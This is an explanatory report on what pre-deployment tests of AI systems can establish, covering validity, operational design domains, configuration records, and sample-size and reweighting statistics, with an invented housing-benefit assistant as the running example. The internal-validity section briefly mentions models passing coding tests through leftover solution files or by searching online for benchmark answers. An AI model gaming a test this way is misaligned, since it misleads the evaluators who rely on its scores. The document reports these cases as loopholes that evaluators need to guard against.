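# What pre-deployment assessments of AI systems can and cannot establish

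## What an assessment examines and what it claims

In a pre-deployment assessment, an assessor tests and reviews an AI system before its release to support a stated claim about it. The claim may concern the system's accuracy, safety, fair treatment of different groups, or lack of some dangerous capability. The assessor gives the system questions or tasks, grades its answers, reads its documentation, and writes an assurance report, which sets out what the evidence supports and with what limits.

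An assessment tests one version of a system, on particular days and with particular questions. After release, different people use the system, word their questions differently and sometimes get a different version. A condition is anything that can differ between test and use, such as the language of a question, the operator's instructions to the model, the documents the system can search, the number of people using it at once, or whether a component has stopped working. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes pre-deployment testing as the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning systems, but a narrow one, because data, users and uses shift after release.

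### Who carries out the tests

The assessor may be the developer's own staff, an outside firm that the developer or a customer hires, or a government institute, and their access to the system differs. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams usually have full access, including to the training data and the inside of the model. Hired auditors typically get partial access, which lets them read documentation and test protocols and run tests under controlled terms. Government agencies have something between partial and full access. Academic researchers and civil-society groups are mostly limited to typing inputs and reading outputs.

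In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the organisation with the most complete records of a system often has an interest in the outcome of the evaluation. They still see value in a developer's own evaluation, because some useful measurements are impossible without the developer's records. They ask for openness about data, definitions and assumptions, and for independent replication where possible.

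Government institutes also write guidance for other assessors. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly tests of what a model can do.

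### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained set of numerical weights, and a model version is one fixed set of them. A product name may not identify a single version, because a supplier can change the weights and keep the name. Members of the public usually use a system, which is the model together with everything an operator has put around it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) compares the model to an engine and the system to the complete product.

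When a user sends a question to a question-answering assistant, an input filter checks it first and may block it. The system then searches its retrieval corpus, the collection of documents from which it can draw passages, and gives the model the best matches. The model also receives the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator wrote in advance. The model writes an answer, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. An answer can go wrong at any of these steps. A test of the model alone would miss errors such as a search that returns last year's rules or a filter that removes an essential sentence.

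The same weakness also takes different forms in different systems. Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that a model on its own might make up a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy, and a system with authority to act might refund the wrong person. The institute therefore treats scores on public benchmarks (standard question sets such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond) as a starting point at most. It advises evaluators to access the system the way its users will, to reproduce its tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, and to seal the test environment off from live services.

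Model tests are still useful because some claims are about models. To find out the most that a model can do, an evaluator will rewrite prompts until the model no longer refuses or misunderstands them, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives advice on doing this well. An assessor who wants to know how a public service will treat its callers should instead leave the operator's prompt unchanged. Assessors need to decide which claim they are testing before they set up the test, because the right set-up depends on the claim.

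### Three kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports a claim. Construct validity concerns whether the assessor measures what the claim is about. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that predicts how long an employee will stay in a job. An employer who treats a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence draws an unsupported conclusion, even if the forecast is accurate, because people also leave over working conditions or for better offers.

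Internal validity concerns whether a test result came about for the reason the assessor supposes. If a model passes a set of programming tasks because someone left the solution files in the test environment, its score is not evidence of programming skill. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the loopholes that evaluators should look for, along with models that search for benchmark answers online. Mukundan and colleagues, who use "internal validity" somewhat more broadly than is usual in statistics, describe a subtler case, in which a dataset contains an accidental cue and splitting it at random puts the cue in both the training and test portions. A model can then do well on the test portion without the competence that the test is supposed to show.

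External validity is whether a test result holds under the conditions of use. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2016 study of a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. Measured against ophthalmologists' judgements of existing images, the system caught most cases and raised few false alarms. A clinic with poorer cameras or a different mix of patients cannot assume it will get the same results. Mukundan and colleagues would accept relying on the system for the detection task the study covered, but would want further validation before it guided referrals in a particular clinic.

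The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the same three kinds in the playbook to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Measure 2.3, in NIST's *Measure*, bears most directly on external validity. Under it, an organisation demonstrates performance for "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and documents its measures. NIST's reason is that tests on fixed datasets can only predict effects from an approximation of expected use. It suggests testing in conditions that nobody has optimised and recording how the measurement setting differs from the place of deployment. No test environment matches a real one completely, so readers need this record to judge how similar the conditions were. Under Measure 2.5, organisations should also document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed the technology.

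NIST is revising the framework. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not concern test conditions, but the wording and numbering of the items could still change. The principle has more formal standing in Europe, where the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

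### What a complete claim names

In an invented example, a city plans an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, a payment towards rent. The assistant searches the city's rules, forms and guidance notes and writes its answers from what it finds. Before release, an assessor gives it 600 prompts in English, using one model version, one system prompt and the document collection as it stood in March. Six answers are materially wrong, meaning that a resident who acted on one would misjudge an entitlement, a sum or a deadline. None of the six is a severe error, defined here as one that could cause a household to lose its home or several months of payments.

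Suppose the city now announces that its assistant is 99% accurate. The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence is incomplete until the city adds the following:

- **The task.** The prompts concerned housing benefit. They are no evidence about council tax, or about drafting an appeal.
- **The users.** A resident asking about her own rent writes differently from a caseworker who knows the regulations by number.
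- **The languages.** Every prompt was in English.
- **The configuration.** This is everything that fixes how the tested system behaves: model version, system prompt, settings, tools, filters and retrieval corpus.
- **The period.** The tests have dates, and a claim about future use also needs an end, which may be a day in the calendar or an event such as a change in the benefit rules.

When a claim leaves out an item, readers tend to take it to mean "any". An adviser whose clients write in Spanish will see 99% and assume it applies to them. A fuller statement might be "In tests from 9 to 13 March 2026, the assistant in configuration HB-1 gave materially wrong answers to 6 of 600 English questions of the kind residents ask about housing benefit, and none of the errors was severe." This is longer, but readers can tell at once whether it covers their case. It is still only a record of results.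 To estimate how the assistant will perform for residents next month, the assessor has to allow for chance, which a confidence interval does, and then for every condition that may have changed.

The statement also mixes two kinds of claim. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates a system's requirements, which express what its makers or users want from it, from its safety, which concerns harm to people and their surroundings. A system can meet its requirements and still do harm. The count of six wrong answers concerns a requirement for accuracy. The absence of severe errors is closer to a safety claim, and it needs separate evidence because a few severe errors could barely lower a good average.

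The missing items depend on who will use the system and for what, so no universal test will supply them. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for public comment until October 6, 2026, therefore offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles faced this problem earlier and have a term for the conditions a claim covers. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of operating conditions its makers designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016 and mentions limits of environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road type. Standardland's *ODD* reproduces two examples. One is a feature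 that drives only on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather. The other is a driverless vehicle that operates only in a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

The domain limits what testers have to cover and what the developer has to prove. Nobody can list every situation a car might meet, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) requires first that test cases cover all the essential scenarios inside the stated domain. According to *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund and Warg, 2025), a developer argues from evidence that a function is free of unreasonable risk in its intended context, which the domain specification describes. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for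 instance by handing control back to a human driver. If the developer cannot show enough safety within the defined conditions, further restrictions may be necessary.

Regulators have taken up the idea. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Under the earlier draft, manufacturers would have to define the domain and show that they had validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

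In 2023, Khlaaf proposed extending the concept to AI systems in general. She objected that most assessments of algorithms examined a system's general properties without asking where and how anyone would operate it. This made risk intractable to evaluate for general-purpose models, because their possible applications, and therefore their possible harms, were unlimited. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no procedure exists for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf's scheme describes a domain under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the interfaces and components through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or language, and the assets at stake. A general-purpose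 model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

The domain is part of the main result, because that result is an average over conditions and changes when their mix changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car needs human intervention once in 10,000 miles on highways and ten times in 10,000 miles on city streets. A company that does 90% of its testing on highways will report 1.9 interventions per 10,000 miles, while one that does 90% of its testing in the city will report 9.1 for the identical car. Neither figure is the car's "real" rate, because each describes the car on a particular mix of roads and has no definite meaning without it.

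Companies testing automated vehicles in California have had to report how often the automation disengaged, and outsiders have been tempted to rank the companies by these figures. Lin and colleagues object that developers choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so the reported rate reflects those choices as well as the system. They conclude that a claim about a system's performance must include the conditions it covers. Their argument concerns comparisons between systems already on the road, but it also applies to a single system before release, since its error rate is an average over the cases the assessor included.

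A second reason to fix the domain early is that an assessor who sets it after seeing the results can exclude the failures. If all six wrong answers from the housing assistant concerned lodgers, the city could declare lodgers out of scope and announce a perfect score. Narrowing the domain is sometimes the right response to bad results, as the York guidance allows, but the real system must then be restricted in the same way, so that lodgers reach a human adviser. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run anything.

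The analogy with cars is imperfect. A car can carry sensors for rain and darkness, and a text assistant can recognise that a question is in Spanish, but the assistant has no comparable way to detect that a rule changed last week or that a supplier has replaced the model behind a product name. Somebody has to keep a record of such conditions and compare it with the live system.

### The configuration record

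The record lists everything that fixes how the tested system behaves, in enough detail for another person to rebuild it or to notice a change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates and the settings. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's advice on test environments adds tools, filters and memory. For the housing-benefit assistant the record might look like this, with every entry invented:

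| Field | Entry for configuration HB-1 |
|---|---|
| Model version | Supplier's fixed release of 12 January 2026, called by its full identifier |
| Provider | Supplier's own hosted service |
| System prompt | Version 7, full text attached |
| Settings | Temperature 0; medium reasoning effort |
| Retrieval corpus | March collection: 214 documents, frozen on 2 March 2026, file list attached |
| Search settings | Five best-matching passages per question |
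| Tools | Document search only |
| Filters | Input filter for personal data, version 3; output filter for abusive language, version 2 |
| Memory | Off; every prompt opens a new session |
| Application code | Identifier of the exact code version |
| Access route | The same web service that residents will use |

Some of these fields matter more than they appear to. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision or limiting how much text the model can take in. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Some variation between runs remains even at zero, so recording the temperature does not guarantee identical answers. The full text of the system prompt needs to be on file because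 someone could edit it without changing the version number.

An assessor with limited access may be unable to fill in every line. The assessor should mark any missing line "unknown" and narrow the claim to match. If the supplier will not disclose the model version, for example, the results describe only whatever the supplier was serving during the test.

The test ran from 9 to 13 March, with prompts submitted one at a time and every component working. These operating conditions limit the claim as much as the configuration does.

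### Established, argued, not assessed

Once the assessor has the claim and the record, they can give each condition of use one of three labels. A condition is *established* if the assessor tested it with an adequate sample. It is *argued* if the assessor infers the result from tests of something else, using an assumption stated in the report. Otherwise it is *not assessed*. The labels for the housing-benefit assistant are as follows.

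| Condition | Established | Argued | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | None | All others |
| System prompt | Version 7 | Version 7 with a new office telephone number, assuming the number has no effect on answers about the benefit | Any rewritten prompt |
| Retrieval corpus | March collection | March collection plus documents on parking permits, assuming the search never returns them for benefit questions | A collection with amended benefit rules |
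| Model version | Release of 12 January | The same release from another of the supplier's data centres, assuming an identical set-up | Any later release |
| Operating conditions | One prompt at a time, all components working | Ordinary weekday traffic, assuming load affects waiting time only | Heavy load, failed components, hostile users |

What counts as "adequate" in the first definition depends on the claim. Six hundred prompts may be enough to estimate the overall rate of materially wrong answers in English, but if only a dozen came from students, they establish very little about the rate for students. Even if none of the 600 answers contained a severe error, the system could still make severe errors on rare occasions.

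"Not assessed" means that the assessment provides no evidence about how well the assistant handles Spanish, which it may do perfectly well. The label is still useful because a reader who finds no mention of Spanish cannot tell whether the assessor tested it and found nothing wrong or never thought of it. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure and to justify the omission.

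The middle label is the easiest to abuse, because almost any condition can be moved into it if the assumption is generous enough. "Argued, assuming that the model performs equally well in all languages" follows the format but adds no information, because the assumption repeats the conclusion. An assumption is more useful when somebody could find out that it is false without repeating the whole assessment. The city can check the assumption about parking permits this way, by adding the new documents, running the 600 searches again, and seeing whether any of the new pages comes up.

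## What a sample of test prompts establishes

The housing-benefit assistant gave materially wrong answers to 6 of its 600 test prompts. To estimate its error rate on the questions that residents will send, the assessor must make assumptions about how those questions relate to the test prompts.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a system's accuracy on the test's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy over the wider population of questions that the test represents.

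The share of correct answers is usually used to estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. If the assistant always gave the same answer to the same question, running the 600 prompts again would produce the same six errors, so its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 99%. But its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because another 600 questions from the same population might have produced two errors or eleven.

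Real systems also vary from run to run. If an assessor puts each of n questions to the system k times, the variance of the estimated generalized accuracy is (B + W/k)/n, where B measures how much the chance of a correct answer differs between questions and W measures how much the answers to a single question vary. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so B drops out and the variance is W/(nk). Repeating the same questions therefore makes the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise only by reducing W/(nk), and the assessor has to add new questions to reduce B/n.

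Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then say that one model did better on these questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

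The report also demonstrates a technique from other fields, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each system. It gives narrower intervals than simple averaging but requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, their results varied less between runs on the same question but more between questions. An assessor with a limited budget would therefore gain more on that task from adding questions than from adding runs.

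For the city's purpose, generalized accuracy is the relevant quantity. It still concerns only questions like those in the test.

### What 600 prompts support

Six errors in 600 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.2% for the error rate, using the standard exact method (Clopper-Pearson). If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample of this size would contain six or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The city's "99% accurate" therefore becomes "between about 97.8% and 99.6% accurate on questions of this kind".

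The assessor found no severe errors in the sample, but the true rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of finding no severe errors in n prompts is (1−p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is just under 0.5% for 600 prompts. This bound is approximately 3/n.

The same formula shows how many clean prompts an assessor needs for a stricter claim. The sample sizes below come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which analyzes tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. The last column applies the formula to the housing test.

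| Rate the assessor wants to rule out | Clean prompts needed (95%, one-sided) | Chance that a system with this rate gets through 600 prompts clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.4% |

An assistant that made a severe error once in 1,000 answers would probably pass the city's test without making one. If residents then asked it 10,000 questions a month, it would make about ten severe errors a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs about 30,000 test prompts with no severe errors. If one severe error occurs, the assessor needs about 47,000 prompts in total.

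Kaur objects equally to dismissing such tests as worthless. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, that is strong evidence that the harm occurs in fewer than one in 100 answers. Developers can report the upper bound on the harm rate, instead of "no harmful outputs observed", without collecting more data. One reproducible failure shows that a system can make an error, but a clean result never rules that error out.

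### Why related prompts count for less

All these figures assume that results are independent, meaning that once the system's error rate is known, the result on one prompt gives no information about the result on the next. Test sets often break this assumption, because a writer who has thought of one situation tends to produce several wordings of it. Retrieval breaks it too. If twenty questions depend on the same outdated guidance note, the assistant may get all twenty wrong.

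Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect to get an effective sample size. The design effect is 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a related family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the city's 600 prompts had been 60 situations in ten wordings each. With a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 600 prompts would provide about as much information as 316 independent ones. If all ten wordings always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be 60, and the upper bound on the rate of severe errors would rise from 0.5% to 4.9%.

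The correction is an approximation, and Kaur advises assessors not to put the effective size into the exact formula as if it were a real count. She recommends reporting the ordinary exact interval alongside one from a model that represents the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial.

A report also has to state what it counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of the documentation for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Of 328 test prompts, four produced a response that the graders judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counted by prompt, this gives an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users. When a human expert attacks the model with a hundred probes, each adapted to the last reply,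 the whole series counts as one trial.

### The range for untested traffic

Even a very large independent sample supports claims only about the conditions it was drawn from. Kaur gives the extreme case of a system that fails only on inputs that almost never occur in the test but make up nearly all of real use. Without an assumption about how test inputs relate to those in real use, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

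A limit becomes available once the assessor knows how much of the use lies outside the test. Let q be that share, let p be the error rate under the tested conditions, and let r be the unknown error rate in the rest. The overall error rate is

(1−q)p + qr.

The test gives no information about r, but r is a rate, so it must be between 0 and 1. The overall error rate is therefore between (1−q)p, if the assistant makes no errors in the untested part, and (1−q)p + q, if every answer there is wrong. If p is 1% and 15% of residents will write in languages other than English, the overall error rate is between 0.85% and 15.85%.

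The width of this range is q, whatever the size of the test. Allowing for sampling error in the 600 prompts widens it slightly, to between about 0.3% and 16.8%. If the assessor used 60,000 English prompts and again found 1% errors, the range would run from about 0.8% to 15.9%. Using a hundred times as many prompts would narrow the range by less than 1.5 percentage points, because the extra prompts only improve the estimate of p, and almost all of the uncertainty is in r.

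Fifty prompts from the untested part would narrow the overall range far more. If they were a random sample of what those residents ask and all fifty answers were correct, the error rate there would be below about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If p is 1%, the top of the overall range would then fall from 15.85% to about 1.7%.

The city could also reduce q. With p at 1%, it could leave at most about 2% of the traffic untested if it wanted to be certain that the overall error rate was under 3%. It might get q that low by sending questions in other languages to a human adviser, provided the assistant recognises them reliably. Usually q is an estimate, perhaps from the records of an existing telephone service, and the assessor should say where it came from.

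The upper end of the range, where the system gets every Spanish question wrong, shows how much of a headline figure rests on beliefs about untested conditions. It is not a forecast, since few people would expect a system to do that badly. Mukundan and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which the data leave several accounts of a hidden attribute equally possible and more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. They propose asking whether the planned action would be justified across the whole range that the evidence leaves open. A city that would release the assistant at a 1% error rate but not at 10% cannot justify the release from this test alone. It needs either a further test or a stated assumption about the other languages.

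### Reweighting the results

Sometimes the test includes every kind of question, but in the wrong proportions. The assessor can then calculate an error rate for each kind and average the rates, weighting each by its expected share of questions in use. Suppose 480 of the 600 prompts were simple questions about eligibility and produced two errors, while the other 120 concerned a change in someone's income and produced four. The error rates are 0.4% and 3.3%. If residents ask the two kinds equally often, the expected overall rate is about 1.9%, nearly double the 1% in the test.

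Statisticians usually express this as a weight on each test result, equal to that question type's share in use divided by its share in the test. Here an eligibility question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and an income question gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The new estimate is also less certain than the old one, because it depends more on the smaller group. Four errors in 120 prompts are compatible with an error rate from about 0.9% to 8.3%.

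The method needs overlap: every kind of question that occurs in use must also occur in the test. If residents ask about appeals and the test contained no such questions, calculating the weights would require dividing by zero, and no other choice of weights could recover the missing results. If the test contained only a handful of appeal questions, the weights could be calculated, but two or three answers could dominate the estimate. Mukundan and colleagues describe a common failure of overlap in hiring, where an employer mostly observes the performance of people it hired. A model that works well on past employees may not work for the kinds of applicants the employer used to reject, and reweighting the employees' data cannot supply the missing data on those applicants.

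The groups also have to be narrow enough. If the income questions in the test all involved a pay rise and those in use mostly involve a lost job, the test's rate for income questions may not apply in use.

Reweighting also assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Researchers call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift and a change in that relation concept shift. If the city raises an income limit in April, residents may ask the same questions in the same proportions as in March, but some answers graded correct in March will be wrong. Every weight would then equal one, so reweighting would leave the outdated estimate unchanged.

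### How far a random split can mislead

Developers commonly test on a randomly chosen part of the data they collected. That part has the same mix of inputs as the rest, so the result can overstate performance on new devices and people. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) measured how much for indoor navigation in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*. They trained classifiers to recognise a smartphone's position from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field in a German silver mine, where satellite signals do not reach.

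Two people made eleven walks through the mine with three phones in a single bracket. The classifiers had to choose among 95 classes, most of which combined a stretch of tunnel about 25 metres long with a walking direction. The researchers trained each of 112 configurations of inputs and training settings under three arrangements. They split the recordings at random in the first, tested on a phone that had supplied no training data in the second, and tested on a person and a phone that had both supplied none in the third. They measured precision, which is the share of a classifier's reports of a class that were correct, and averaged it over the classes.

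The median precision was 0.992 with the random split, 0.797 with the new phone, and 0.532 with the new person. The random split overstated the precision of individual configurations by a median of 0.14 for a change of phone and 0.41 for a change of person. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores tended to do worse on the new phone and the new person, so a developer who had used the random split to choose the best configuration would have tended to choose badly.

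Much of the inflation comes from overlap between windows. The classifier reads the recording in windows of up to 14 seconds, and neighbouring windows can start a fiftieth of a second apart. Two 14-second windows that close together share 99.86% of their data, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. When Platte and colleagues spaced the windows further apart, the random-split scores fell, although the smaller training set may account for some of the fall.

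The researchers returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a phone model that had not existed during training, carried by the person whose recordings they had held out. They could reach only 42 of the 95 classes. For the best type of input, the unchanged classifiers had a median precision of 0.42 on those classes, against about 0.02 for guessing. This drop does not measure the effect of time alone, because someone had removed the original markers and the team had to reconstruct their positions. When the researchers counted an answer one segment away as correct, the median rose to 0.64.

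A second mine showed the same pattern, with the best score falling from 0.999 to 0.826 for a new phone and 0.611 for a new person. Both experiments involved only two people and small classifiers, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict how a text assistant will behave, but the same method of testing applies. If 40 volunteers write questions for a housing assistant, and the developer adjusts it using some of the questions and tests it on the rest, a random split will put questions from the same volunteers in both sets. Setting aside all the questions from ten of the volunteers would better test how the assistant will handle new people.

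### The cost of covering combinations

An assessor can label more conditions "established" by testing them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the city plans to use its assistant in five languages, with four document collections, three system prompts and two model versions, and wants to know how the assistant behaves in normal operation, under heavy load and when one component fails. With the three operating states, that makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 360 combinations.

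To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in fewer than 1% of answers in a given combination, the assessor needs 299 prompts answered without a severe error, or 107,640 across all 360 combinations. That confidence applies to each combination separately, so one with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing. If all 360 had that rate, about 18 would pass. To show with 95% confidence that all 360 bounds hold together, the assessor needs 884 such prompts per combination under a standard correction, or 318,240 in all.

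A claim about the average requires far fewer prompts. If the assessor draws 299 prompts at random from all 360 combinations, in proportion to their expected use, and none produces a severe error, the assessor can claim that the average rate is below 1%. Yet the system could make a severe error every time for residents in a combination that accounts for half a percent of the traffic without pushing the average above 1%.

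Software testers often use pairwise coverage as a compromise, choosing combinations so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Five languages and four document collections form 20 pairs, and each combination contains only one of them, so the design needs at least 20 combinations. Twenty are enough if testers try each language with each collection and set the other conditions by a simple rule. With the languages numbered 0 to 4 and the collections 0 to 3, the remainder when language plus collection is divided by 3 determines the system prompt, the remainder when language plus twice the collection is divided by 3 determines the operating state, and whether language plus collection is odd or even determines the model version.

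This design is good at finding faults that depend on one condition or on two together, such as a collection whose Spanish documents the search cannot read, but it can easily miss faults that depend on three. The 20 tests cover only 20 of the 60 combinations of language, collection and operating state, so they have a two-in-three chance of missing a fault confined to one combination.

Pairwise coverage also doesn't measure how often the system fails when a pair occurs, only whether the pair was tested. With one prompt per combination, a fault that spoils one answer in ten will usually go unnoticed. If the assessor runs 299 prompts in each of the 20 combinations, 5,980 in all, and finds no failures, the results establish an upper bound on the failure rate for each of those 20. For the other 340, the assessor can at best argue for the bound by assuming that no third condition changes the result.

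### Older limits on showing that software is safe

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear software faced the problem of rare failures decades ago, in a more extreme form. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure.

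Butler and Finelli also examined a proposed shortcut, the reliability growth model. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and extend the trend in the failure rate to predict how reliable the latest version is. In one set of test data, removing six bugs had reduced the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after the 23rd bug was removed. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

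Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. They used Bayesian reasoning, in which the observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the prior expresses a particular kind of ignorance, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand, and the observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

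They were just as cautious about applying results from one setting to another, and knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

Few assessors of text assistants need to show failure rates of one in a billion, but they reach the practical limit sooner because somebody has to grade the answers. If grading takes five minutes per answer, 29,956 prompts require about 2,500 hours.

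### Replies to the limits

The most obvious reply is that faster computers make longer tests possible. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that simulation had made very long tests feasible. They thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging outputs were trustworthy. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, though others often credited them with one. How much an assessor can show depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

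Even a small chance that the test was faulty can greatly weaken a claim of a very low error rate. The formula for untested traffic applies again, with q now the probability that something was wrong with the test. Suppose a sound test would guarantee a severe-error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the grading was faulty and knows nothing about the rate in that case. The chance of a severe error in the next answer could then be as high as about 1%, a hundred times the claimed rate. Testing more prompts with the same faulty grader would not help.

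Prior evidence is a stronger reply in principle. A developer with a long record of similar systems has relevant evidence before testing begins, and Bayesian methods can include it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that expert judgement will remain part of such claims, so experts should express their confidence formally. Littlewood and Strigini had shown that an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failing, must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins. Even a good record justifies less confidence than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first five uses, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success in the sixth at six in seven.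 A new language model may also differ from its predecessors in ways that make their record a poor guide.

Assessors can also combine tests with other evidence in a structured argument. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers first state their claims explicitly. The argument might then include a proof about one component, or a design feature that stops certain failures from reaching the user. In the housing assistant, a rule that sends every question about eviction to a human adviser would remove one source of severe errors, and the assessor could test that rule separately. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that combined evidence justifies more confidence than any single source, but they calculated that the gain would usually be far too small to meet the most demanding targets. A proof also applies to a formal description of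 the system, which may differ from the system people use.

A recent method for estimating the rate of a rare failure is to make the failure common, measure its rate, and use that to calculate the original rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, do this for failures that a developer has tried to suppress through fine-tuning, or further training. In one test case, they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to write a program that securely compares two secret codes. The failure is a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information about the codes. The model typically produces no failures in 2,000 attempts.

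At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The method compares these probabilities before and after fine-tuning, then reverses the change and continues past the original model until failures become frequent. In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers amplified in this way contained the failure. The probabilities of those failing answers also show how quickly the failure rate rises with amplification. The researchers use the measured rate and this slope to extrapolate the failure rate, along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, back to the model that users would receive.

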